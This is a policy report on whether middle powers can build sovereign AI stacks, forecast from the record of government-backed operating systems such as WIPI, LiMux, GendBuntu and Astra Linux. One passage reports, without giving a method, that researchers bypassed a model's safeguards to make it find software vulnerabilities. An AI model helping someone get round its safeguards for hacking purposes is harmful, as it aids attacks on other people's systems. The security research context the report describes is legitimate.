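# Can middle powers build independent AI stacks? A forecast from past attempts to replace dominant operating systems

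## The question, its terms and what would count as success

Sovereign AI projects are government-backed efforts to build computing capacity, AI models or datasets at home, so that a country depends less on foreign suppliers. South Korea, Chile, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates all have them, and *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 184. Most are too young to judge by their results. But governments and companies have been trying to break away from dominant operating systems such as Windows and Android for about forty years, and the outcomes are public. Those outcomes are a starting point for forecasting the AI projects, provided the two kinds of project are similar enough and "success" means the same thing in both.

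### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released its two most advanced models, both built on the same underlying system. Fable 5, the public version, had heavy safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says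 the letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

A report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, prompted the controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic was still talking to the government about partners abroad.

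The nineteen-day outage caused little practical loss, since foreign customers had used Fable 5 for three days and every other Anthropic model kept working. The legal precedent matters more. Mayer Brown's lawyers point to three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely in the cloud, without receiving the technology itself, did not count as an export. The industry had relied on those opinions, but the June letter treated such use as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a commentary published in the days after the order, calls the order's breadth unprecedented. A customer with staff in Canada sued, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its authority.

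Allies had little reason to think they were exempt. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the order. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that the episode demonstrated a dependency that had until then been theoretical, since users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy.

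Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans drew the wrong lesson. In his account, US officials reacted hastily to an alleged security flaw with the only tool they had, and a White House that wanted to coerce its allies has less damaging ways to do it than ordering its most profitable companies to shut down services. He is probably right about the motive. But a ministry that relies on a foreign model loses it in a shutdown whether or not the supplier's government meant harm, and Reiners himself reports that nobody was offered reassurance. When the European Union joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June, its most senior digital official asked for guarantees of future access to American chips and models and did not get them.

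The order worked because users reached the models over the internet, on machines that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. It would not have affected someone running a downloaded model on their own hardware, much as the Chinese phone maker Huawei kept the open part of Android when it lost Google's services in 2019.

### The layers of an AI stack

Engineers use "stack" for the layers a service rests on, each of which needs the one beneath it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes AI as a five-layer cake: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. With data as a layer of its own, the stack looks like this from the bottom up:

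- **Energy.** Large AI installations need a steady supply of electricity on an industrial scale.
- **Chips.** Most of the work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do very many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones.
- **Data centres.** These are the buildings, networks and cooling that make thousands of chips work as one machine. Their total calculating capacity is "compute".
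- **Data.** A language model learns from text, images and code, so a country whose language is rare online starts with less.
- **Models.** A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters or weights, until it predicts its data well. Running the finished model for users is a separate job, which engineers call inference and which needs far less hardware at any one moment.
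- **Agents and applications.** This is the part people see: chatbots, coding tools, and agents that act for a user inside other programs.

A closed model, such as Fable 5, stays on its owner's servers, and customers send it requests. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model. A government can download such a model and train it a little further on local text, or it can train its own from scratch, which costs far more.

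Owning one layer of the AI stack does not give a country control of the next. CNAS estimates that the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI. "Frontier" here means the capability of the best models available to the public at a given date. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. A country that builds a national data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies and fills it with Nvidia chips has moved its dependence from cloud services to chips. The move can still be worthwhile, because a supplier can switch off an account more easily than installed chips, but the next order of chips remains subject to Washington's approval.

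### The middle powers, and where Russia fits

In this report, a middle power is a state with real economic or technical weight that is neither the United States nor China. Diplomats have used the term for decades, but *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) finds no agreed criteria or list. It suggests that the category could include most of the G20 apart from the two superpowers, or at most seventeen states. Chatham House, the London institute, defines middle powers in AI as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still want to influence how the technology develops. This definition suits the report better because the G20 list omits the United Arab Emirates, which together with Japan accounts for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that CNAS could find in public documents.

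This report counts Russia as a middle power, although it fits the term awkwardly. Patrick expects Russia to reject the label because of its nuclear arsenal, permanent seat on the UN Security Council and imperial ambitions, and he doubts that a state with a reputation for destabilising others can have a middle power's diplomatic influence. Neither point affects whether it can build software. Russia trails both leaders in AI, depends on foreign components, and has had a stronger motive than almost any other country to replace them since Western suppliers left in 2022. Excluding it would leave out the state that has tried hardest under pressure to replace foreign technology.

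*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, ranks the European Union beside the United States and China because its members together lead in every layer except computing hardware. But the Union is not a state, and its members are middle powers, so what they build jointly counts here as a middle-power project. China is a superpower in AI, but it depended on foreign operating systems for decades, so its attempts to replace them belong in the historical record. Its enormous home market makes those attempts an uncertain guide to what Canada or Korea could do.

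### Operating systems and the applications barrier to entry

An operating system is the software that runs a device's hardware and lets other programs use it. Windows does this on most personal computers, and Android and Apple's iOS do it on nearly all phones. Programmers write an application for a particular operating system, using its functions to draw a window, open a file or take a payment. The application usually fails on a different system until somebody rewrites it or builds a translation layer.

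Over time, a successful operating system therefore gathers an app ecosystem: the applications, the developers who write them, the store that distributes them, and background services such as maps, messaging and payment. Much of the value to the user comes from this ecosystem, so a phone without a banking app is a poor one even if its operating system is excellent.

This creates the problem that defeats most challengers, the applications barrier to entry. Users avoid a system with few applications, and developers avoid a system with few users. The phrase became well known through the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, in which Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson used it in 1999 to explain why a rival could not simply write a better Windows. Better quality does not solve the problem, because developers decide whether to support a new system based on how many customers it has today.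 Paying developers to support the system early can help. So can captive demand, meaning users who must adopt a product because a government or employer orders it, though requiring civil servants to use a system attracts only the kind of software they need.

Whether AI has a barrier of this kind is one of the main uncertainties in the comparison. Changing models looks easy because a person can ask any chatbot the same plain-language question, but replacing an agent that holds the user's passwords, permissions and payment details may be harder.

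### Forecasting from a reference class

People planning a project tend to estimate when they will finish from their own budget, staff and schedule. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that such forecasts are too optimistic. They recommended first finding a set of comparable past projects, called the reference class, and calculating the share that succeeded, called the base rate. The forecaster then adjusts the base rate for what is special about the present case.

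Forecasting from past attempts has two serious weak points here. First, the success rate will differ depending on whether the forecaster counts all attempts at a new operating system, only those with government backing, or only those that followed a cut-off, and that choice can decide the forecast. Second, the forecaster needs to define success before looking at the outcomes. In an invented example, twenty governments each try to replace a foreign operating system. All twenty get something running, eight still maintain their version five years later, two win a tenth of their home market, and none sells abroad. The base rate of success is then 100, 40, 10 or 0 per cent, depending on which of these results counts as success.

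### Why people disagree about sovereignty

The aim of building an independent AI stack is usually called sovereignty, but serious institutions use that word to mean different things, so it is a poor term for a forecast.

CNAS defines a sovereign AI project as a government-backed initiative with an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. This definition is sensible for compiling an index, but a project can meet it as soon as the government announces the budget, even if nobody ever uses the result. Projects with foreign partners also qualify. More than three-fifths of the projects in the index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

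Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that strengthen a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI, and they say explicitly that it does not mean autarky. They consider control of the whole stack "structurally infeasible for almost any country", because the choke points range from minerals to talent and are spread across too many places. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a state maps its dependencies layer by layer and spreads them among several partners. This is reasonable policy advice, but it gives no threshold for success, because any state that diversifies its suppliers has moved along the spectrum.

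The CSET analysis argues that policymakers lack a language for "partial sovereignty", which is how countries build in practice. Singapore, one of its five country cases, relies on American and Chinese technology while trying to keep control of governance, data and applications. The analysis also cites the World Economic Forum, which defines sovereignty as reducing reliance on foreign AI by developing domestic capabilities, and IBM, which defines it as the capacity of a nation or an organisation to control its own AI technology. A bank that runs a foreign model on its own servers would meet IBM's definition but do little to meet the World Economic Forum's.

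*AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), explains why "sovereignty" still has no settled meaning after earlier disputes over internet and data sovereignty. "Harder" definitions require an entirely domestic stack, which most countries cannot afford. "Softer" ones require some strategic control, but may give false comfort because vendors keep the real leverage. The meaning also varies by layer. Sovereign compute can refer to where a data centre is located, the nationality of the firm that owns it, or the origin of its chips. The Stanford researchers prefer to define sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and rearrange them when necessary.

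The vagueness of "sovereignty" is also political. Two senior officials of the same US administration used the word in opposite senses within five months. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* recounts that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told governments at a summit in India in February that they could have sovereign infrastructure, data and models now by buying American ones. On 23 June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department called the whole idea a trap. His *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* describes a nationally built AI stack as the surest way to stay a generation behind. The order that ended every foreigner's access to Fable 5 was then eleven days old and still in force.

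### Four grades of independence

A forecast needs a test of success that a country could fail. One such test is to grade what the country would still have if foreign suppliers cut it off. The same four grades apply to operating systems and AI.

| Grade | Operating system | AI | Left after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | A foreign system on machines under one's own control | A foreign model on computers under one's own control | The present version, without updates |
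| Adaptation | One's own maintained version of someone else's open code | One's own maintained version of someone else's open weights | The present version and the skill to change it |
| Own product | One's own system, with at least 10% of the home market for two years running | One's own model, with at least 10% of the home market for two years running | A next version, if the hardware for it is at hand |
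| Rival | An own product that also takes 10% of sales abroad | An own product with a lag under six months, and no need of foreign permission to train the next model | A next version that keeps up |

Ordinary access over the internet ranks below the lowest level of the scale. The fifteen partner countries had this kind of access to Mythos 5, and it was useless to them on the evening of 12 June.

Some expensive projects may fall short even of operation. CNAS lists an Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud costing $3.54 billion, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and the American company Oracle as its operator. The project meets its stated aim of keeping the emirate's data in the emirate. But if Oracle's staff run the machines, an order to Oracle could shut them down, and the project falls short of operation in the strict sense.

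Many national model projects are adaptations. Of the 25 in the CNAS index that disclose which model they started from, 14 built on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. The builder keeps its copy whatever the US government does, but it has no guarantee of access to the next Llama, and a model becomes outdated quickly when the best models improve every few months. A country that maintains its own version of Linux or Android instead has to keep merging the original developers' security fixes, or write its own, for as long as the system is in use.

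The step up to own product has two requirements. First, domestic developers must decide and write the next version. For a model, that means training from scratch, while an operating system may still reuse open components such as the Linux kernel, the core that controls the hardware. South Korea's A.X K1, from a consortium under SK Telecom, meets this requirement because its 519 billion parameters were trained from scratch, in about 73 days. Second, the product must hold a tenth of its domestic market for two years. A.X K1 appeared in December 2025, so it could not meet this requirement before December 2027 even if it became popular immediately.

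The ten per cent threshold is a judgement, and a threshold of five would pass more projects. It should be high enough that a commercial developer would regret ignoring the system. Requiring the share to last two years rules out a single large government purchase that nobody renews. The share includes people required to use the system, so one that reaches ten per cent by decree still counts, though it may keep that share only while the decree is in force.

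The two technologies need different tests for the top grade. Foreign sales are good evidence of an operating system's success because foreign buyers are not acting out of patriotism or on government orders. Foreign use is weaker evidence for an AI model, which may attract users because it is free and lose them within weeks to a better one. A better measure is the model's lag, the number of months since the best public model first reached the level it has now. How much a lag matters depends on what Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives.

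The clause about permission is there because a developer can build an excellent model and still might not be allowed to build the next one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese initiative building models for robots and industry with money from 44 companies and organisations. Its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs would leave it exposed to US jurisdiction, and as long as that was true, Noetra would not qualify as a rival, however good its models were.

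Even so, a stack can fall far short of using only domestic parts and still count as a rival. CNAS holds that no country fully controls what frontier AI needs, including the United States, which relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from overseas. Requiring full control would therefore put the forecast for every middle power at zero, which would be uninformative. Woodward and Rogoyski place the limit for states with little existing capability in the middle of the scale. They think these states can control how they run and deploy AI and govern their data, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

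The scale measures only independence, which is unfair to some projects. Singapore's SEA-LION models exist partly to avoid what Tanner and colleagues report as a perceived "West Coast American bias" in existing models. If they work well in the region's languages, they have served that purpose, and it hardly matters whose weights they are built on. A government with this goal should say so and judge the result by language tests. It should not justify the spending by the danger of being cut off and then present good translation as evidence of success.

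### Wording that cannot fail

In 2026, the first draft of Russia's AI law reserved the word "sovereign" for models that Russian citizens and companies had developed and trained in Russia on Russian datasets. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that companies replied that no such model existed, because every Russian developer used foreign components and open datasets. The revised bill allowed training on non-Russian data, so more Russian models might qualify without any change to the models themselves.

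The law also has a second label, "national". IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* describes it as open to models with foreign components, as long as those components are open source. According to the law firm Denuo, writing about the draft, the components may include whole foundation models, and Russian businesses already build on Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. A Russian company can therefore adapt a Chinese model and receive the state's "national" label. On the four grades, that is adaptation, which is a real but limited achievement.

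Goals without a numerical target leave similar leeway. The Abu Dhabi cloud counts as a sovereign AI project under CNAS's rule and as sovereign infrastructure within the country's borders in Kratsios's sense. It also moves the emirate further along Tanner and colleagues' spectrum, even though it might suddenly go offline.

A forecaster can prevent this by writing the question so that a stranger could settle it later. Whether "South Korea will achieve AI sovereignty by 2030" comes true depends on who is judging. A stranger could settle "On 31 December 2029, a model that a South Korean company trained from scratch will have held at least 10 per cent of AI assistant use in South Korea for two years" if the forecaster also names in advance whose usage figures will decide it.

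## Recording the outcomes: operating systems backed by governments

Since the 1980s, governments have tried to move schools, phone users, police officers and whole ministries onto operating systems that no foreign company controls. Eight attempts have gone far enough to judge by the four grades. They range in size from the offices of one German city to the Chinese state, so the table records the same facts for each.

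| System | Who paid | Base | Who had to use it | Peak use | Cost | Position in 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRON, Japan | Matsushita, with official backing | New Japanese design | Schools, as planned | Almost none | Unknown | Dropped around 1989 | None |
| WIPI, South Korea | Government and industry | Korean software layer for phones | Every handset maker | Nearly all new phones | Unknown | Mandate ended in 2009 | Own product, until 2009 |
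| Red Flag, China | Chinese Academy of Sciences, state funds | Linux | Some ministries | Unknown | Unknown | Closed in 2014 | Adaptation, until 2014 |
| Kylin and UOS, China | Their developers and state buyers | Linux | State agencies and firms | Over 16 million installations (Kylin alone) | Unknown | Growing by order | Adaptation, perhaps own product |
| LiMux, Munich | The city | Linux | City staff | 14,800 of 29,000 users | €23 million by 2013 | City voted in 2017 to return to Windows | Adaptation, then reversed |
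| GendBuntu, France | The Gendarmerie | Linux | Its own staff | About 85,000 PCs | Claims a large net saving | In use | Adaptation |
| Astra Linux, Russia | Its developer and state buyers | Linux | State bodies and firms | Disputed | Unknown | In use | Adaptation, perhaps own product |
| Aurora OS, Russia | Rostelecom, a state-controlled telecoms company | Sailfish, from Finland | Officials, state company staff | Hundreds of thousands of devices | Unknown | In use | Adaptation |

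Cost is the weakest column. Only Munich has a usable total, so the record can't show what governments usually pay per user.

### School computers in Japan and phones in Korea

BTRON was the personal computer version of TRON, a family of operating systems that the computer scientist Ken Sakamura began designing at the University of Tokyo in 1984. In the late 1980s, Japanese officials planned to put BTRON in schools, with Matsushita, the company behind the Panasonic brand, supplying the system. The plan would have avoided the applications barrier, because pupils use whatever the school buys, and publishers of teaching software would have had one large market to write for.

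The US government treated the plan as a trade dispute. Education Week's *Japan's Decision on Computers For Schools Miffs Administration* (October 1988) reported that a deputy US trade representative had protested to Japan's trade ministry about Matsushita's exclusive contract. The Americans called the plan a non-tariff barrier, meaning a rule that keeps imports out without taxing them, because schools would stop buying computers that ran anything else. The TRON consortium's willingness to license the system to anyone did not settle the dispute. According to Tech Monitor, a trade news service, Matsushita gave up its BTRON computer because it feared a boycott of its products in the United States. Tech Monitor also reported that the annual American report on trade barriers cited Tokyo's support for TRON in schools.

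BTRON therefore gets no grade. It collapsed before anyone could find out whether teachers liked it, so it is weak evidence about software but better evidence about the companies that governments choose as partners. Matsushita presumably had far more to lose in the American market than it could gain from Japanese schools. A sister system, ITRON, spread through Japanese industry as the operating system for chips in appliances, cars and cameras. Users didn't install applications on these devices, so ITRON never faced the applications barrier.

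South Korea went further and made its standard compulsory for the whole market. In the early 2000s, Korean developers had to adapt each phone game to several operators' platforms and then to dozens of handsets. The standard, called the Wireless Internet Platform for Interoperability (WIPI), was a software layer between a phone's operating system and its applications. In theory it could run programs written for either Java or BREW, a platform from the American chip company Qualcomm. Web 2.0 Asia, a blog about the region's internet business, credits WIPI with saving Korean developers a good deal of time, though in practice it had minor flaws.

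The US Trade Representative (USTR) fought this plan too. According to USTR, Korea had originally intended WIPI to be the only technology phones could use to download content. In 2004 the two governments agreed that Korea would keep its mandate but operators could add other platforms, including BREW, which Converge Digest says about 7 million Koreans were using.

The rule took effect in 2005 and protected local manufacturers. Foreign firms found it too expensive to build phones that complied, according to The Financial Express' *Korea signals lifting of handset barrier*. Nokia, then the world leader, was virtually absent from the country, Motorola had less than 5 per cent of the market, and Apple kept the iPhone out. Cult of Mac's *South Korea Opens Market To iPhone, Others* put the combined share of Samsung and LG at 90 per cent.

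Criticism of the narrow choice of phones grew, and in December 2008 the regulator agreed to drop the mandate from April 2009. McStay (2008), in *Door Opens for Apple iPhone in Korea*, quotes an official who said that the industry worldwide was moving to general-purpose mobile operating systems and that consumers would gain from wider choice and more price competition. Olsen (2009), in *South Korea approves sale of Apple's iPhone*, reported that the regulator approved the iPhone in September 2009.

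WIPI is the only one of the eight systems that clearly passed the test of holding a tenth of its home market for two years, because the law required phone makers to include it for four years. It counts as an own product for that period, although it was a layer on top of an operating system and not a complete one. It kept its share only as long as the mandate lasted. Samsung later built a worldwide smartphone business on Google's Android, so the mandate may have helped Korean manufacturers, but it left Korea without a software platform of its own.

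### China's first attempt and its second

The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up Red Flag Software around 2000 to sell a Chinese version of Linux. Akarinohon's *Red Flag Software*, an encyclopedia entry, says that in January 2000, during a quarrel with Microsoft, ministries received orders to replace Windows 2000 with Red Flag. Slashdot, quoting the news site ZDNet, says the company was once the world's second-largest Linux distributor, with partners such as Oracle and Dell.

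Red Flag earned very little after the order. It never earned more than 10 million yuan in a year, according to the South China Morning Post, and the government covered the shortfall with subsidies. In 2013 it stopped paying its staff, and by December it could not pay for water and electricity. The newspaper reported that 150 employees were claiming about 15 million yuan in unpaid wages. Red Flag closed in February 2014 after one of the Academy's institutes failed to pay a subsidy of 40 million yuan.

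A market analyst quoted at the time blamed a weak brand, a lack of sustained investment and foreign rivals such as Red Hat. Another likely reason is that officials never fully stopped using Windows. In 2016, sixteen years after the order, Microsoft and a state-owned electronics group founded a joint venture to make a special edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government.

Beijing's current campaign has tighter control over what offices buy. Bloomberg's *China orders government, state firms to dump foreign PCs* (2022) reported that central agencies and state-backed companies had two years to replace foreign-branded computers with Chinese ones running Chinese operating systems. This meant replacing at least 50 million machines in the central government alone. Purchasing rules introduced in 2023 required "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems, and every processor on the approved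 list was Chinese. TechSpot's *China pulls the plug on Windows 10 for government machines* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed six government purchasing guides from December 2023 to May 2026 and found that five did not recommend Microsoft. The sixth listed the special edition of Windows, with extra management requirements.

Then, in August 2026, the Ministry of State Security told some state-linked bodies to uninstall that edition several months before its planned retirement in February 2027. *China removes Microsoft Windows at state users ahead of plan* (2026), a Bloomberg report, names Kylin and Tongxin, the maker of UOS, among the Chinese companies with replacements for Windows. Both companies' systems are versions of Linux.

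But the campaign is behind schedule. TechHQ's *China retires last Windows desktops for homegrown Linux distro* reported in 2024 that government services had until the end of that year to replace the last 20 per cent of their Windows installations. In 2026 the security ministry was still ordering the removal of Windows from official machines.

*China releases Linux-based KylinOS V11 to strengthen the nation's OS ecosystem* (Wu, 2025) reports Kylin's own figures of more than 16 million installations and the largest share of China's Linux market for fourteen years running. But most Chinese computers don't run Linux. TechHQ put Windows at 85 per cent of the country's desktops in 2024, which leaves 15 per cent for Kylin, UOS, Apple's Macs and all other systems.

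A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Chinese buyers take around 40 million new PCs a year, so if a PC lasts six years, about 240 million are in use. Kylin's 16 million would be under 7 per cent of that even if all of them were PCs, and some are not, since Kylin also runs in China's space programme. UOS would add to the total. The 50 million computers in the 2022 order would be about a fifth of all PCs, so China could lift its own systems past the ten per cent threshold through official purchasing alone. Very few middle powers have a large enough state to do the same. Kylin and UOS remain classed as adaptation until a count of all PCs shows that China's own systems have passed the threshold.

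### How captive demand works, and where it breaks

All eight governments or agencies relied, or planned to rely, on users who had no choice. The stages are nearly always the same: someone orders the switch, offices buy the new system, staff learn to use it, missing applications become apparent, and some people get permission to keep the old system. A project can fail at any of these stages.

A government can easily order a switch, but the order may have little backing, as with Red Flag. An order also lasts only as long as its supporters stay in power. Korea dropped WIPI in a new president's first year, and Munich's council voted for Linux in one decade and against it in the next.

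The purchase matters more, because an office that has already bought its next batch of computers with the new system has to make an effort to go back. The French Gendarmerie, a military force that polices the countryside and smaller towns, used this well. In an interview for *Poste de travail Linux* (Lecrivain, Hicks and colleagues, 2022), a study for the French administration, Stéphane Dumond said that the force replaced a sixth of its PCs each year, and that from 2010 every replacement came with GendBuntu, its own version of the Linux distribution Ubuntu. Officers therefore got Linux on a new machine with a better screen, and senior managers who had put off the change were left waiting for new equipment.

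Retraining ordinary users was a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Before the main rollout, the Gendarmerie put one Linux PC at the reception desk of each station. A different officer sat there every day, so everybody eventually used it. Staff got one day of training on the new office software and none on Linux itself.

The resistance can come from the technicians instead. Nicolas Vivant, who ran similar projects in the neighbouring French towns of Fontaine and Échirolles, told Lecrivain and colleagues that his hardest problem was his own IT department, whose members felt they were throwing away ten years of skill. Fontaine did not force anyone to switch at first. After tests and a year of calls for volunteers, a tenth of its roughly 600 PCs ran Linux, which gives some idea of how many people will switch without being ordered to.

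Missing applications cause most of the serious trouble. A government can tell its employees which system to use, but it cannot make a foreign company rewrite its laboratory software for 80,000 police officers. Because of this applications barrier, the government must decide for each program whether to replace it, rewrite it, turn it into a web page that works in any browser, or keep a Windows machine for it.

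The French tax authority still runs Windows on its 110,000 to 115,000 PCs, although it already uses free office software. Tomasz Blanc, its head of information systems, told a parliamentary inquiry that ten years earlier some of the authority's tools ran only on Windows (minutes in Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 39*, 2026). It has since replaced or modernised those tools, and its remaining worry is whether it could distribute security fixes and new software to all its PCs as efficiently without Windows. Blanc said that moving an entire information system towards sovereignty takes about a decade.

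The last stage is dealing with exceptions. Some are unavoidable, and refusing them all will annoy people with specialised jobs. A few Windows machines are a nuisance, but an organisation with thousands has to employ two support teams, test every new program twice and explain why some employees have the system that everybody else wants.

Even a fully successful government migration covers only government employees, and they need too narrow a range of software to attract most commercial developers. South Korea's WIPI mandate avoided this limit by applying to every company that sold phones, but as a result consumers waited more than two years for the iPhone.

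### Why Munich went back and the Gendarmerie did not

Munich and the Gendarmerie started at almost the same time with almost the same software. In 2003, as Microsoft's support for Windows NT was coming to an end, Munich's council voted to move to open-source software. Interoperable Europe's *Limux* (2008), a European Commission case study, reports about 14,000 computers, 170 applications and seventeen separate IT centres, each with its own way of doing things. The council chose to migrate gradually over five years. The planners wanted to avoid running two operating systems side by side, which would be very demanding for administrators, and they meant to develop open-source and web-based replacements as the old programs became outdated.

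The rollout took nearly ten years, until 2013. By then, according to Silicon UK, about 14,800 of the city's 29,000 users had LiMux. That was roughly the number of desktops the project first planned for, but the administration had grown much larger. In February 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, and that November it approved €49.3 million for Windows desktops as part of an €89 million overhaul of the city's IT.

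People still argue about why Munich dropped Linux. Anne Hübner, a Social Democratic councillor, told The Register (*Munich council*, 2017) that users were unhappy and that about half of the roughly 800 programs the city needed did not run on Linux. Kristina Frank of the conservative CSU said that developing everything itself had left the city 10 to 15 years behind the market. But a spokesman for the foundation behind LibreOffice, the free office suite that Munich used, called the decision political. Softpedia (2017) reported that Munich's own IT chief said Linux was working fine and the complaints had been dealt with. A report the city commissioned from Accenture, a Microsoft partner, found that the most important problems were organisational.

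The reversal probably happened when it did because of politics. The mayor who took office in 2014 favoured Windows, and his coalition had the votes to switch back. But the move to Linux was only half finished. About 40 per cent of users were already on Windows by 2017, and the city had moved its mail servers to Microsoft. Few politicians would have campaigned against Linux if 95 per cent of the staff had been using it without trouble.

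Dumond's account explains much of how the Gendarmerie got to that position. In the early 2000s, the force began turning its software into web applications to save money, and in 2008 it noticed that it was close to being able to change the operating system underneath. It then listed every program that still depended on Windows, sorted by how hard each would be to replace, and worked through the list until 2013. Units whose programs were hardest to replace switched last. When support for Windows XP was ending, the force moved about 30,000 remaining PCs to Linux in six months.

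The Gendarmerie and Munich differed in how they handled macros, the small programs that people write for themselves inside spreadsheets and documents. Staff at Gendarmerie headquarters had built many in Microsoft Office. The Gendarmerie refused to help rewrite them. It asked what each was for, and where many offices had the same need, it built one proper tool. Dumond heard from the technical head of Munich's project that the city paid contractors to rewrite macros and never finished. This account is second-hand, but it fits the thousands of document templates that the city still had in 2017.

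The force also kept quiet about its plans. In 2008 it told Microsoft that it was only trying one Ubuntu machine per station. When Microsoft returned three years later to discuss Windows 7, it learned that 30,000 PCs had already switched to Ubuntu. By then, Dumond said, going back would have cost too much. He had only three people working full time on the migration, and the force paid Canonical, Ubuntu's publisher, for support. Canonical once made a special version of Ubuntu's kernel for the Gendarmerie because the standard one didn't work with the force's new Intel processors.

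General Marc Boget, who now runs IT for the French police and Gendarmerie, testified under oath in May 2026 that 1,054 of the Gendarmerie's 80,000 PCs (1.3 per cent) still ran Windows. Dumond's earlier figure was 5,000 of 90,000. According to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, the inquiry's final report in July presented the force as a counter-example to the rest of the French state.

Savings did not determine whether a government kept its new system. Munich went back to Windows even though Canonical's Ubuntu blog had put the whole cost of LiMux at €23 million by August 2013, against an estimated €34 million for upgrading Windows and Office. The Gendarmerie's savings are hard to pin down. Boget gave a figure of €534 million in avoided spending since 2004, which is about €24 million a year and includes the force's smartphones. Years earlier, a Gendarmerie officer said in an Ubuntu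 case study that Windows would cost €2 million a year more than Ubuntu for the same work. The two figures measure different things, and the smaller one is closer to the price of the operating system alone.

These are only two cases, and they differ in ways unrelated to method. Gendarmes do similar work in thousands of stations under one chain of command. A city runs kindergartens, building permits and waste collection, and it exchanges documents all day with outsiders who use Microsoft Office. City governments also face elections, which the Gendarmerie does not. Most of the evidence for the Gendarmerie's success comes from its own managers, though a sworn count of Windows machines is hard to dispute. A ministry that wants to copy it should probably spend its first years replacing applications, without changing the desktop operating system.

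### Schleswig-Holstein, still under way

The north German state of Schleswig-Holstein is now attempting the move to Linux that Munich abandoned, on a larger scale. The project covers 60,000 computers, the entire state administration, according to *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026), an interview with the minister in charge, Dirk Schrödter. The state switched its email and office software first and has now begun switching the operating system. In September heise online (2026), a German technology news site, reported that more than 200 employees of the State Chancellery in Kiel, the premier's office, had moved from Windows to Linux.

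The state expects to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off investments of €9 million, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reports a study in which 49 per cent of state employees viewed the switch to open source positively.

It is too early to grade this project, because the 200 people in the Chancellery are only a third of one per cent of the planned total. A premier's office is also probably an easy place to begin, since its work is mostly documents and email. The specialised programs in courts, tax offices and police stations are likely to be harder. If the share of Windows exceptions is still above a third in 2030, Munich will be the better guide to what happens next. If the share is below a tenth, the Gendarmerie will be the better guide.

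### Russia and the missing denominator

Russia is the only country on the list whose main foreign suppliers have left. It had a head start because its military had wanted its own operating system for years. Around 2008, the company RusBITech began developing Astra Linux from Debian, a free Linux distribution, for agencies that handle classified files. RusBITech's successor, Astra Group, listed its shares in Moscow in October 2023.

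Since 2016, Russian state bodies have had to justify buying foreign software when an official register lists a Russian equivalent. In March 2022, a month after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Putin signed a decree banning state bodies and many state companies from using foreign software in important critical infrastructure from the start of 2025. They had less than three years to make a kind of change that Blanc, who has 5,000 IT staff at the French tax authority, estimates takes about ten.

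Astra has claimed 76 per cent of the operating system market. This is almost certainly its share of Russian-made systems only, because web traffic counts continued to show Windows on the great majority of Russian desktops after 2022. The grade depends on this difference, because with 76 per cent of Russian-made systems, Astra would reach a tenth of all PCs only if Russian-made systems ran on at least 13 per cent of PCs. If the 76 per cent is a share of revenue, it is even weaker evidence of use, since most Windows computers in Russia generate no new sales. Astra clearly earns the adaptation grade, because its developers maintain and change their own version of Linux without needing anyone's consent. The own product grade is possible but unproven.

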